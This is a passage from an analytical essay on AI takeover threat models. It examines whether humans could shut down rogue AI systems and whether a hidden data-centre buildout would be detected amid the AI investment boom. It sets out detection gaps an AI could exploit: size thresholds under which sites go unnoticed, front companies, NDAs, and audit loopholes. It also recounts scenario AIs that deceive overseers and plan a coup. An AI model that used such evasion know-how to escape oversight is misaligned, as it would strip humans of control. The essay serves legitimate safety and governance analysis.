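Only the headquarters contains anything physical that satellites or inspectors might uncover. In the other accounts, the buildings and machines are in plain view, and their owners can truthfully explain why they bought them. These accounts therefore barely challenge the second premise, that a seizure of control leaves traces, but strongly challenge the third, that someone recognizes them in time.

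### What people could still switch off

Whichever order events took, AI systems would still need human labour until robots could replace it. A sceptic can reasonably object that if people can still cut the power, it is unclear in what sense they have lost control. In the scenario by Kokotajlo and his colleagues, Agent-5 could plausibly launch a coup in December 2027, but it holds back because people could probably still "pull the plug".

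People could disrupt the infrastructure an AI runs on in several ways. A company can shut down its servers within hours. A government can order a utility to disconnect a data centre, although backup generators may keep it running for a while. Cutting off the supply of new chips would take years to have much effect, because the old ones would keep working. Maintenance workers could refuse to go in, if enough of them acted together.

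Each of the four routes would interfere with these switches differently. A company deceived by faked work would see no reason to stop its servers, and shutting down one site would leave an undiscovered headquarters running. After a coup, the plotters or officials who obeyed them would have legal authority over the power supply. In *AI 2027*, the government and OpenBrain agree in August 2027 to have an emergency shutdown system for data centres where anyone detects something suspicious. Agent-4 arouses such suspicion a month later, but the committee leaves it running.

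The MIRI writer calls "we can just shut it down" a fabricated option, meaning something that is physically possible but that nobody should expect to happen. When Thomas Edison died in 1931, the US government considered cutting off electricity nationwide for two minutes as a tribute. Critics said it would cost tens of millions of dollars and endanger lives, and President Hoover settled for a voluntary one-minute dimming of lights. The writer adds that the 2003 blackout, which affected about 50 million people for 29 hours, may have killed as many as 90. Anyone who proposed causing comparable damage on purpose would face organised opposition.

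These comparisons only partly support the writer's argument. Hoover faced no danger, so the Edison story shows that people resist pointless disruption, which tells us little about whether they would accept it when necessary. Blackouts come without warning and affect hospitals along with everyone else, while a government could give notice and disconnect data centres selectively. A single government could also act on its own territory without the worldwide agreement that the writer considers out of reach, although systems elsewhere would keep running. The writer's point about belief still holds, because people will accept major disruption to avert a danger only if enough of them think the danger is real, and some experts would probably still be saying that the systems were safe.

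Karnofsky adds that people could put themselves at a military disadvantage by switching off the AI systems they used. They would lose the work and robots those systems provided, while systems at a hidden headquarters kept running, so they could end up with fewer resources than the side they were trying to stop.

Some rulers in history have depended on the people they ruled. A note in *AI 2027* compares a rogue AI that allies itself with a foreign power to Hernán Cortés. After escaping from the Aztec capital, Tenochtitlan, Cortés destroyed it with an army made up mostly of native soldiers from Tlaxcala and other rival city-states. These allies could have deserted him, but they had their own reasons to fight the Aztecs. Spain then ruled Mexico for three centuries while relying on native labour. The parallel is imperfect, because Spain could send reinforcements and epidemics killed much of the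 native population. Still, Spain's need for native workers did not by itself give them the means to end its rule.

So while AI systems still depended on people, people could in principle take back control, and the practical question is whether they would do so before the dependence ended. Suppose they had a 5 per cent chance of doing so each year, which is an invented figure. If AI systems needed people for fifty years, Lee's median estimate, AI control would have only about an 8 per cent chance of lasting that long (0.95 to the power of 50). If they needed people for ten years, the period within which Cotra thinks self-sufficiency is more likely than not, the chance would be about 60 per cent. The answer to the dispute about robot hands and repair jobs therefore also affects how permanent an early seizure of control would be.

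The yearly chance that AI control ends would probably change over time. It might rise if the AI systems governed badly, or fall as staff at hospitals and utilities forgot how to work without them. The systems could also shorten the time they depended on people by steering investment into robots, as Agent-5 does in *AI 2027*. In that scenario, only about two and a half years pass between the last plausible chance for humans to keep control and the killing. If the yearly chance were 5 per cent, AI control would have about an 88 per cent chance of lasting that long.

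## How well can a large hidden buildout be detected?

Karnofsky's headquarters is the only route to control described so far that includes a physical site its owners would want to keep secret, so it is the fairest test of the second premise, that acquiring large resources leaves traces outsiders can detect. There is no public record of an AI system secretly building a data centre, so the evidence has to come from human behaviour. Researchers map data centres whose owners publish little about them, smugglers have moved AI chips past customs officers, and governments have spent decades looking for weapons plants that other governments were hiding.

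### Finding a data centre from outside

Epoch AI keeps a public database of large AI data centres. According to its *Methodology*, a search usually starts with a company announcement, a news story or a social media post. The *New York Times*, for example, reported that Amazon had data centres in Mississippi. Once the researchers knew that some were in Madison County, they found a large patch of freshly cleared land in satellite images of the county. They recognised the buildings on it because they had already identified similar ones in Indiana. They also find sites by accident. While looking for one of Meta's data centres, they came across others belonging to Amazon and Microsoft.

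A modern AI data centre differs from a warehouse or factory in combining cooling units on the roof or around the walls, a row of backup generators, and a substation that connects it to the grid. Public records supply much of the other information about a site. In the United States, companies normally need an air-quality permit for diesel generators. The application gives the number and capacity of the generators, and often the site's address and owner.

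The cooling equipment also reveals a site's size, because chips turn nearly all the electricity they use into heat. One building at Google's data centre in Omaha, Nebraska, has seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 metres across. Epoch AI's model used those measurements to estimate a cooling capacity of 210.5 megawatts (MW). A permit for the site lists a water flow of 144,480 gallons per minute. Engineers count three gallons per minute as one "ton" of cooling, or 4,396 watts, so that flow corresponds to about 212 MW.

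Most estimates are less exact. Epoch AI expects its estimates of the power used by a site's computing equipment to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time, so an estimate of 100 MW usually means between 71 and 140 MW. Its researchers once misidentified the type of cooling at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin and estimated 1.5 GW, far too much for a building of that size. Amazon's standard data centres can each hold tens of thousands of chips but have no obvious cooling fans outside.

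The method also works in countries that publish few permits. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) describes a site in Inner Mongolia with an estimated 170 MW of computing equipment. Its chips have the combined performance of about 81,000 Nvidia H100s, AI chips that analysts use as a unit of measurement. In an image from August 2026, coloured smears over some of the fans showed that they were turning, which helped Epoch AI conclude that one of the buildings was operating.

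Heat cameras are even better at showing whether equipment is running. In 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI was powering its Colossus data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, partly with gas turbines. The Southern Environmental Law Center, a non-profit legal group, published aerial photographs that showed 35 turbines at the site, although xAI had applied for permits for only 15. The mayor of Memphis said only 15 were running. Aerial thermal images then showed 33 turbines giving off heat.

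A small group with access to an aircraft and a heat camera corrected a mayor about a power plant in his own city. This is good evidence that a large buildout can be detected, but the group knew where to point the camera because Musk had publicised the Colossus data centre from the start. Turbines had also been running there since the previous summer, so detection took most of a year at one of the best-known data centres in the world.

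### Which sizes stand out

Colossus drew about 300 MW with 200,000 chips, or 1.5 kilowatts (kW) per chip. At that rate, 1,000 chips would draw about 1.5 MW and 100,000 would draw about 150 MW.

Other figures roughly agree with 1.5 kW per chip, which is if anything slightly low. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025) uses Nvidia's specifications to put the draw of 100,000 H100s at about 130 MW. According to Epoch AI, cooling and other overheads add 20 to 50 per cent to the power of a site's computing equipment, which would bring the total to between 156 and 195 MW.

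In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) asked how small a data centre must be before outsiders can't tell it from an ordinary building. The table combines the four sizes they considered with the Colossus rate.

| Chips | Power at 1.5 kW per chip | What an outsider could notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 MW | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |
| 1,000 | 1.5 MW | Chillers like those on hospitals, hotels and supermarkets |
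| 10,000 | 15 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers, which are odd on a building of about 2,000 square metres |
| 100,000 | 150 MW | Rows of cooling equipment, a substation and the power demand of a city |

Hidden data centres become harder to detect below around 10,000 chips, because operators can cool them with the same chillers other buildings use instead of cooling towers. Among American commercial buildings, 43 per cent of those larger than about 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 per cent of smaller ones, so a tower beside a small building is a good clue.

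Koopmanschap and Barten also rely on a test by the AI safety researcher Joshua Clymer, who built a program to recognise data centres in satellite images. It found every data centre above 10 MW in his sample and missed all the smaller ones, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 MW. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their threshold rests on this one analysis, and that intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites. They also think that 10,000 or even 100,000 chips could escape notice if someone tried to hide them, though hiding 100,000 would be difficult.

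The weakness of electricity records is that many ordinary sites use power much as a hidden data centre would. A utility would certainly know that it had a 15 MW customer whose demand hardly changed between day and night. But the world has an estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW, and probably more, since the estimate leaves out many company-owned and Chinese sites. Smelters, chip plants, cryptocurrency mines and paper mills also draw power steadily around the clock. Northgate Storage, in its old paper mill, would have replaced one constant load with another.

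Whether a 10,000-chip threshold is reassuring depends on what a smaller site could do. An H100 can perform about 2 × 10^15 simple operations per second. Karnofsky assumed that one copy of a human-level AI system would need 10^14, so each chip could run 20 copies. A 1,000-chip site, in a building that looks like a supermarket from above, could then run 20,000 copies, about as many as a large company has employees. Real systems fall well short of a chip's peak speed, and nobody knows what a human-level system would need, so the true number of copies could be far lower or higher. The threshold will also become less useful if developers keep finding ways to get the same abilities from fewer chips.

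AIs at a site like that could think, write software and send emails, but they could not make weapons without the permits, deliveries and workers that Lee described, or somebody else's factory. So the objection is fairly strong against a hidden industrial base but weak against a hidden site that only runs AI workers.

### Counting chips instead of buildings

Investigators can also start from chip production. TSMC makes almost all of the most advanced chips, and only three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. Anyone who can estimate total chip sales can compare them with the number of chips in known buildings to estimate how many are unaccounted for.

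Epoch AI does this to measure its own coverage. Its coverage began in November 2025 with 13 sites, all in the United States. By September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, it had 86 sites with an estimated 44 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity. Its estimate for early December 2026 was 46 per cent, with a 90 per cent confidence interval from 30 to 79 per cent. The rest is not necessarily hidden, because Epoch AI concentrates on large sites that opened in 2024 or later, and says that the many sites below 100 MW could together hold a great deal of computing power. Still, the best public map leaves out roughly half of the world's AI computing capacity, and Epoch AI cannot say precisely how much.

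It is easier to find out who owns AI chips than where they are. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, about 1.1 million were in China and 3.4 million belonged to smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace most of these too, which would leave around a million. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of any hidden cluster.

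A million chips would draw about 1.5 gigawatts, so the limit is very loose. Governments could tighten it by working together. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes a proposal from the AI Futures Project, the group that produced *AI 2027*, for the US and China to control AI chips jointly. The group estimates that the two countries could track down 98.5 per cent of existing chips through customer records and visits to the largest data centres. Even then, if the total were 20.2 million, about 300,000 chips would be unaccounted for, 50 per cent more than Colossus had, though they would probably be scattered among many owners.

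Chip smuggling into China gives some evidence of how well governments can track AI chips. Since October 2022 the US has required licences to export its most advanced AI chips to China. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington research organisation, estimated in 2025 that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand AI chips were smuggled into China in 2024, with a central estimate of 140,000. Running 140,000 chips would take about 210 MW. Outsiders could tell that the trade existed and was large, but their highest estimate was more than ten times their lowest, and they did not know where most of the chips had gone.

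The prosecutions give some idea of how long such schemes last:

- In August 2025 prosecutors in California charged two people with exporting chips to China without licences from October 2022 to July 2025, nearly three years.
- In November 2025 prosecutors in Florida charged four people over a scheme that they dated from September 2023, just over two years earlier. One of the companies involved was called Janford Realtor. According to the prosecutors, it had never handled a property deal.
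- In December 2025 prosecutors in Texas announced a guilty plea in a case involving at least $160 million of chips, which smugglers had exported or tried to export between October 2024 and May 2025, about eight months.
- In March 2026 prosecutors in New York charged three people connected with the server maker Super Micro, including one of its founders. They alleged that a company in South-East Asia had bought about $2.5 billion of servers since 2024 as part of a scheme to divert them to China.

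These periods tend to overstate how long detection took, because investigators usually know about a scheme for some time before they charge anyone. In the Florida case, for example, agents stopped some of the shipments. But the list contains only schemes that failed, and undiscovered schemes may have run for longer.

An AI system would also have an easier task than the smugglers. They broke the law by sending chips to China, and customs officers, chip companies and the FBI were all looking for illegal exports. A company in Ohio that bought 1,000 chips for its own servers would break no export rule, so none of these investigators would have a reason to visit it.

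### What governments could see of each other's projects

Researchers who study possible AI treaties have looked closely at how to detect secret data centres, because a treaty that limits AI would do little if its members could break it unnoticed. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) assesses ten ways to check compliance. A government could use five of them without the other side's permission: satellite and heat images, reports from insiders, electricity monitoring, customs data and financial records. Three more require inspectors to visit data centres, chip factories or AI developers. The last two would need chips that report their location or signal misuse, and governments and manufacturers would first have to agree on how to make them.

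Each detection method has gaps. Satellite images show only the outside of a building and may miss an underground site entirely. Electricity data can expose false reports. Economists, for example, compared China's power use with its reported growth and suspected that the growth was exaggerated. But coarse measurements may reveal only large violations. Customs records would show a sudden surge of chips into a region with no declared data centres, but not chips made domestically.

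Insiders can reveal hidden activity that cameras can't detect. In 2016 the bank Merrill Lynch paid $415 million to settle a case over its misuse of up to $58 billion of its customers' money a day. Three whistleblowers had exposed the misuse, and they later received $83 million between them.

Wasil and colleagues looked for ways to detect forbidden data centres and training, and left the detection of forbidden inference to later research. That gap matters because a hidden headquarters might never train a model, since it could run copies of one that somebody else had trained. Inspectors who found the site would have to work out what the copies were doing.

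Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) trust satellite images much less. In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, which draws on 18 expert interviews, they treat the images only as a supplement because a well-hidden site could escape them. Of the six approaches they consider strong enough to matter, three use devices in or beside the chips, and these devices need years of development. The other three rely on people: whistleblowers, staff interviews and spying.

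One argument for relying on human sources to detect a hidden buildout is that large AI projects involve too many people to keep a secret easily. OpenAI credited 287 contributors to GPT-4, Meta credited 529 for Llama 3, and Google credited 1,254 for Gemini. These lists leave out most of the people who build and maintain the data centres. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty with commentary, includes ventilation technicians and hardware suppliers among the people investigators could interview.

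This method would work less well against an AI system's own project, as Baker and colleagues partly anticipate. They note that AI may eventually do the work of many engineers, which would leave fewer people who could disclose the project, though people would still have to build and repair the facility. They suggest that developers could train AI engineers to report violations, but that would not help if the AI engineers were committing the violation.

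The people who remained might also be unable to blow the whistle, because they might not know what the project was for. A ventilation technician who serviced Northgate's servers could tell an inspector everything she knew, and the inspector would learn only that a storage company had a lot of servers.

The methods work better in combination. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (2026) considers developers who spread their training over many small sites to avoid attention. It concludes that no single tool would be enough against a determined state, but that chip tracking, whistleblowers, financial investigation and spying together would restore the ability to find such a project. This is plausible for a state, which must move large amounts of money and chips and trust many officials. But it assumes that governments have set up these tools and are looking, which no treaty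 currently requires.

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, are more confident about what rival states can already do. They argue that if one state tried to gain dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, using methods from cyberattacks to strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and claim that it "already describes the strategic picture" among the leading AI powers.

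A state can sabotage only the AI projects it has found, so the argument requires governments to be able to watch one another's projects. Hendrycks and colleagues want them to do this through intelligence operations and more openness about data centres. But they also call surveillance of rival projects a "wicked problem", meaning an open-ended one that technical fixes cannot settle. Their account therefore supports the weaker claim that states have strong reasons to watch and some means of doing so.

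If they are right, the objection is stronger in one respect, because an intelligence agency that finds a dangerous project has a government behind it that can act, unlike a satellite analyst or a legal charity. But the agencies would be watching foreign rivals' flagship projects. They would have much less reason to examine a medium-sized company in their own country, and many democracies restrict spying at home by law.

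### Secret weapons programmes

Intelligence agencies have the most experience detecting secret nuclear and biological weapons programmes. Baker and colleagues note that the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites for the United Nations, has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies. The table lists four well-known programmes with approximate dates.

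| Programme | Work began | Who found out | Time until discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manhattan Project, United States | 1942 | Soviet intelligence, through spies | Almost none |
| Natanz uranium enrichment plant, Iran | 2000 or 2001 | An exiled opposition group, which announced it in August 2002 | One to two years |
| Fordow uranium enrichment plant, Iran | 2006 or 2007 | American, British and French intelligence; their leaders announced it in September 2009 | Three years at most |
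| Biopreparat, Soviet biological weapons network | Early 1970s | British intelligence, from a scientist who defected in 1989 | About 15 years |

The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, offers the strongest evidence both for and against the objection. It employed about 125,000 people at its peak and, according to Hendrycks and colleagues, used 0.4 per cent of American GDP. In 1941, Soviet agents were already reporting on the British research that preceded it. In 1942, the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American and British physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin that they must be working on a bomb. But Germany and Japan never grasped how far the project had got, and the public learned of it only when the United States bombed Hiroshima.

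Most of the workers did not know what they were making either. Oak Ridge, Tennessee, grew from farmland into a town of about 75,000 people, many of whom ran the machines that enriched uranium without ever hearing the word "uranium". Lee's argument that factory workers would work out what they were building is weaker if an employer can divide the work finely enough. But the project had wartime censorship and military police, which a private company would not have.

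Natanz took only a year or two to become public, but it was one part of a larger programme. The IAEA reported in 2003 that Iran had been developing enrichment in secret for 18 years. Independent analysts quickly found the site in commercial satellite images, but only after the opposition group had revealed where to look. The buildings had been visible from space before that. Western agencies may have known earlier and kept quiet, so the lag in the table is a maximum.

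Biopreparat lasted longest because it looked legitimate. It was nominally a civilian drug and vaccine organisation, and its institutes did some real medical work. Outsiders knew it existed and could see its buildings, but didn't recognise them as traces of a weapons programme.

Even when a hidden weapons program kills people, experts may disagree for years about the cause. In April 1979, anthrax leaked from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk that was part of the Soviet biological weapons program, and at least 66 people died. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence suspected a weapons accident, but some leading American scientists found the meat story plausible. The argument continued until 1992, when President Boris Yeltsin admitted that the military was responsible.

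Spies, exiles and a defector exposed the programme in three of the four cases. They knew, or had worked out, what it was for, and they had someone to tell. An AI system's human helpers might have neither advantage. The list is also biased in the objection's favour, because it cannot include programmes that nobody discovered.

The largest AI data centres go from empty land to operation in under two years, according to Epoch AI, and xAI said it built the first stage of Colossus in 122 days. If a hidden site took as long to discover as Natanz or Fordow, it could be running before anyone able to respond knew about it.

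Exposing the Fordow plant did not stop Iran from using it. The leaders of three countries publicly disclosed its location in 2009, and Iran began enriching uranium there about two years later. Iran stopped enrichment at the plant in 2016 under an international agreement and resumed it in 2019. The United States bombed the plant in June 2025.

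## Could the AI investment boom hide an abnormal buildout?

The objection's third premise is that someone would recognise the traces in time. One reply is that companies are already building the server halls, substations and gas turbines that ought to reveal a seizure of control, widely and for ordinary commercial reasons. The agencies that found Iran's enrichment plants had an easier task, because few countries enrich uranium and any new plant needs an explanation. Data centres are now too common for a new one to stand out in that way.

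### The size of the boom

Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure in 2025. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. By the end of July the planned total was $745 billion (Morales, *Big tech spends more than $1 trillion on AI infrastructure*, 2026). In October, *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) put it at $720 billion to $740 billion. Microsoft had cut its forecast by $5 billion because suppliers were late delivering capacity, and Meta had raised the bottom of its range by $5 billion. Fitzgerald thinks the four will probably spend about a trillion dollars in 2027 unless the industry slows down.

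A $1 billion cluster of AI chips would be about 0.14 per cent of the 2026 figure. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Doubles Capital Spending as AI Buyers Look for a Payoff* estimates that the same four companies and Oracle were spending roughly $2.5 billion a day, so they would spend $1 billion in under ten hours. On the rough assumption that each chip costs $50,000, including its share of the building, power and cooling, $1 billion would buy 20,000 chips. The 1,000-chip site that could pass for a supermarket would cost about $50 million, or 0.007 per cent of the 2026 figure.

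By these percentages, such a project would add little to the total. That doesn't mean anyone could hide it in Amazon's accounts, where managers approve each purchase, and a front entity would be spending through its own accounts anyway. But outsiders mostly see totals, and those are imprecise. Ten months into 2026, Meta's forecast for the year still spans a $10 billion range.

### Queues, code names and leases

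A data centre needs a grid connection, so the list of companies requesting one ought to be a good place to look for an abnormal buildout. At the end of 2024, the Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which runs most of the state's grid, had requests for 63 gigawatts (GW) from large new customers. *Why Texas Is Making Data Centers Wait* (McEntush, 2026) reports that the queue had reached 474 GW by June 2026, about 90 per cent of it for data centres. That is more than five times the highest demand the Texas grid has ever met.

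Much of this will never be built. McEntush, of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz, says developers routinely apply for several sites at once and many have no customer yet, so planners can't tell which projects are real. Thomas Gleeson, chair of the state's Public Utility Commission, said in June that "a lot of that load will not actually come here".

Nobody has measured the speculative share exactly, but ERCOT gave a rough indication in September when it decided which projects to consider first. National Law Review's *Texas Large Loads* reports that ERCOT put 204 projects (66.4 GW) in its top tier and 158 (127.9 GW) in a second tier, and left out 373 (302.2 GW), about half the projects and three-fifths of the power. Some of the excluded projects may be real but less advanced, and developers were disputing the results.

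Speculative projects make an abnormal one harder to spot. A company with no history or named customer that applies in three counties and withdraws from two is behaving like many other Texas developers.

Secrecy is just as common. NBC News' *How NDAs keep AI data center details hidden from Americans* (2025) reviewed more than 30 data centre proposals in 14 states. In most of them, local officials had signed non-disclosure agreements (NDAs) and dealt with what appeared to be shell companies, which have little business of their own and can conceal who is behind a deal. AI Now Institute's *Ban the Use of Nondisclosure Agreements in Data Center Development Deals* reports that 25 of the 31 Virginia localities with an existing or planned data centre had an NDA. Quartz (2026) describes how developers usually buy land. Intermediaries negotiate for an unnamed buyer and take options on the land before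 the public can review the project. One landowner was offered 35 times what they had paid in 1988, and could learn who the buyer was only by signing an NDA.

Louisiana officials negotiated a $3.6 billion campus, now called Delta Forge 1, under the code names "Project Lightning" and "Project Pixel". Michigan Public reported in *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026) that at least five state senators, the parish tax assessor and every member of the development board signed NDAs. Elsewhere in the state, a legislator told Type Investigations (2026) that he had not known about an Amazon data centre in the parish he represents until it was publicly announced.

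The case closest in size to the imaginary $1 billion cluster is in Beaver Dam, Wisconsin, a city of 16,000 people. City officials kept a $1 billion Meta data centre on a 520-acre site hidden for more than a year, according to Wisconsin Watch. The case shows that a project of that size can stay out of public view in a small place while the people who know about it keep quiet for reasons they consider normal. It doesn't show that a buildout could go undetected by the authorities, because city officials knew about this one.

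The main commercial reason for code names, according to McEntush, is that a famous buyer drives up the price of land. Because companies have this harmless reason for secrecy, it is almost no evidence of whether a project is dangerous. The use of code names also weakens Lee's argument that local officials would insist on meeting the chief executive. In Hood County, Texas, commissioners had to consider a tax waiver for "Project Patriot" without knowing which company would receive it.

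Company accounts also leave out some construction costs. Meta owns only 20 per cent of Hyperion, a campus it is building in Louisiana. Funds managed by the investment firm Blue Owl Capital own the rest through a special-purpose vehicle, a company that investors set up to hold one project and its debts. Meta has a similar share of a project in Texas. Fitzgerald puts the expected cost of the two projects at $41 billion, and says that Meta will start paying rent on the Texas site in 2028 and the Louisiana site in 2029. Meta's share of the cost is about $8 billion. The other $33 billion is not part of its capital expenditure, and Fitzgerald was not sure whether even the $8 billion would be.

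Meta announced the Hyperion deal publicly and lenders studied it closely, so anyone who reads the documents can see how it works. But a hidden buildout would use a structure much like Hyperion's, in which an obscure company owns an enormous building, outside investors supply most of the money, and the site serves someone other than its main owners.

### One abnormal project in 10,000

Suppose investigators have a list of 10,000 projects, exactly one of which is abnormal, meaning that it secretly serves an AI system's bid for control. Their test flags 95 per cent of abnormal projects and 5 per cent of ordinary ones. It will probably flag the abnormal project, along with about 500 of the 9,999 ordinary ones. A given flagged project therefore has about a 0.2 per cent chance (0.95 divided by 501) of being the abnormal one.

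A flag from the test multiplies the odds that a project is abnormal by 19 (95 divided by 5), but those odds start at only 1 to 9,999. The investigators can run a second test on the flagged projects, which raises the odds further for any project it also flags. If the second test is equally accurate and its errors are independent of the first's, both tests will flag about 25 ordinary projects, and a project flagged by both has about a 3.5 per cent chance of being the abnormal one.

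| Independent tests | Ordinary projects that fail them all | Chance that a project failing them all is abnormal | Chance of having missed the abnormal project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 500 | 0.2% | 5% |
| 2 | 25 | 3.5% | 10% |
| 3 | About 1 | 41% | 14% |
| 4 | Fewer than 0.1 | 93% | 19% |

Four tests would be enough to justify a police raid, at the price of a one-in-five chance of missing the target.

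This depends heavily on the two tests being independent. Suppose the first test looks for a shell company and the second looks for an NDA. A developer who wants privacy will probably use both, so the second test will flag many of the same ordinary projects. If it flagged 60 per cent of the 500, about 300 would remain, and the chance that a twice-flagged project was abnormal would be 0.3 per cent, barely higher than after one test. A more useful second test would look at something that commercial secrecy doesn't affect, such as whether the site has paying customers for its computing power.

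The 5 per cent false-alarm rate is also optimistic. In NBC News's sample, more than half of the proposals combined NDAs with apparent shell companies. Using that combination as a test would flag more than 5,000 of the 10,000 projects, and less than 0.02 per cent of the flags would be correct.

Checking which projects are real would help a little. If investigators could rule out half the listed projects as speculative, the base rate would double to one in 5,000, and about 0.4 per cent of the original test's flags would be correct.

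All of these figures are invented except those from NBC News and ERCOT. Nobody has confirmed an abnormal buildout, so the base rate is unknown and may be zero, and a claim that a test catches 95 per cent of such buildouts would be a guess.

### How the unusual becomes normal

A test that flags projects by size works less well during a boom, because more ordinary projects grow large enough to be flagged. Investigators can keep the old threshold and get too many false alarms, or raise it and let larger projects through. The table shows the effect of raising the threshold. Fitzgerald says the four companies spent over $210 billion in the third quarter of 2026, or 84 per cent of their total for 2024, which implies a 2024 total of about $250 billion.

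| Year | Spending by the four companies | $1 billion as a share | Project that would be as large a share as $1 billion was in 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | About $250 billion | 0.40% | $1 billion |
| 2025 | About $410 billion | 0.24% | $1.6 billion |
| 2026 | About $730 billion | 0.14% | $2.9 billion |
| 2027 (Fitzgerald's forecast) | About $1 trillion | 0.10% | $4 billion |

Individual sites have grown in the same way. Colossus drew about 300 MW in 2025. Kern (2026) reports in *Texas' First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX's $24B Starbase* that by September 2026 Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings on a campus in Abilene, Texas, with a total of 618 MW. The $24 billion in the title is the cost of a single project. According to Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, a summary of Financial Times reporting, SpaceX plans to spend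 $278 billion in 2027 to develop the Colossus sites. The plan may not happen, but the amount is more than Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Meta together spent in 2024.

ERCOT now calls a data centre that requests between 25 and 75 MW "medium", though by its own rule of thumb 25 MW would supply more than 6,000 Texas homes on a hot summer day. A site with 10,000 chips, about the size at which outsiders can start to recognise a hidden data centre, would draw around 15 MW, too little to count as medium.

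The boom normalises only the kinds of thing people are building, so no number of data centres would make a private missile factory look ordinary. The boom could also end, and a company that then kept building without obvious customers would face questions it doesn't face now. PYMNTS reports that 52 per cent of the fund managers in a November 2026 Bank of America survey expected at least one of the largest data-centre companies to announce a spending cut within six months.

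### Who is looking, and for what

The base-rate example is less damaging to the objection than it sounds. Checking 501 projects is a lot of work, but a government could do it, and a thorough check would have a 95 per cent chance of finding the abnormal one. Texas did a check of about this size in the autumn of 2026, when ERCOT sent a survey of more than 250 questions to 461 data-centre projects.

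The boom prompted the survey. On 3 August Governor Greg Abbott ordered an audit of data centres that wanted to connect to the grid, and ERCOT paused its approvals. In September he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to those data centres. The agency resumed issuing them in mid-November, before ERCOT had reported its findings, but by the end of the month there was no public sign that ERCOT had ended its pause on grid connections.

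Local governments have also become more demanding. *Before Breaking Ground*, a Federation of American Scientists guide for local officials, reviews 42 local ordinances and ballot measures on data centres. Voters and councils passed two of them in 2024, six in 2025 and 33 in 2026. The collection is incomplete, but the increase is clear. Minnesota Reformer's *Want an AI data center in your city?* (2025) reports that a Minnesota legislator wants to make it illegal for elected officials to sign such NDAs. Microsoft said in March 2026 that it would stop using them with local governments, according to Bisnow's *Tech Giants Have Long Kept Data Center Deals Secret*.

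Shortages also make a hidden buildout harder. Chips and memory have become more expensive, and grid connections are hard to get. A 2025 Texas law, Senate Bill 6, requires applicants for a connection to disclose duplicate requests elsewhere in the state, pay for most of the grid upgrades they need, and prove that they control a site. Each requirement brings the applicant into contact with people who could become suspicious.

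Companies disclose more under pressure. In June only 28 of 377 companies had responded to an earlier Texas survey about their use of resources. After Abbott threatened to deny grid connections to projects that did not cooperate, 95 per cent responded to ERCOT's survey, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Journalists have also used records requests to uncover the Louisiana agreements, and they identified the company behind the Beaver Dam project.

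Whether this scrutiny could expose a seizure of control depends on what information it collects. The Office of the Texas Governor's *Governor Abbott Directs Comprehensive Data Center Audit* (2026) lists five kinds of information for regulators to collect. Four concern subsidies, power, water and the effects on neighbours. The fifth, "the ownership and controlling interests in the project", comes closest to the question of who makes the decisions.

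Texas Public Radio's *Gov. Abbott's data center audit is underway. Here's what ERCOT is asking* (2026) lists the survey's nine sections, including one on ownership and one on the reasons for development. Ed Hirs, an energy specialist at the University of Houston, told the station that developers might object to the questions on finances and ownership, which went beyond what ERCOT needed to decide on grid connections. He is probably right about what a grid operator needs, and that is why such questions are rare.

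The answers about ownership will also stay confidential. ERCOT asked developers for permission to publish only their data on energy, water, noise and location. By 3 December, six projects had agreed. ERCOT then offered to publish the county instead of the exact coordinates, since it thought developers were worried about revealing their sites.

The audit also misses the projects most relevant to a hidden buildout. Mondaq's *Texas Large Load Interconnection Update* explains that the community survey, which contains the ownership questions, applies only to sites of at least 25 MW that are not yet running. At Colossus's rate of 1.5 kilowatts per chip, a site could have more than 16,000 chips and stay below that limit. Northgate Storage, the invented company that bought a paper mill, could have avoided the survey this way. The pause on connections also left out data centres that generate their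 own power and those in parts of Texas that ERCOT does not serve, as Houston Public Media reported in *ERCOT says it plans to complete governor's data center audit by December* (2026).

If Northgate had to answer, it would probably pass. ERCOT already requires some applicants to declare their affiliates, but ERCOT's (2026) form defines these mainly by chains of ownership of at least 5 per cent of the voting shares, and an AI agent that directed the company by email would own no shares. ERCOT can remove a project from its first study group over a materially false statement. That should deter dishonest developers, but Northgate's directors would be telling the truth as they understood it.

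Investors examine the largest companies more closely than any regulator does. According to Finance.ua, the four biggest spenders lost almost $900 billion in market value after they published their third-quarter results. Investors were worried about whether the spending would pay off, so a project that rented out some of its servers at a profit would satisfy them, whatever the rest were used for.

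Journalists come closest to asking who benefits, since they usually try to find the company behind a project's code name. Once they learn that it is Meta or Amazon, they reasonably take that as the answer and move on to jobs, water and tax breaks. They have no particular reason to ask whose instructions the company's managers follow.

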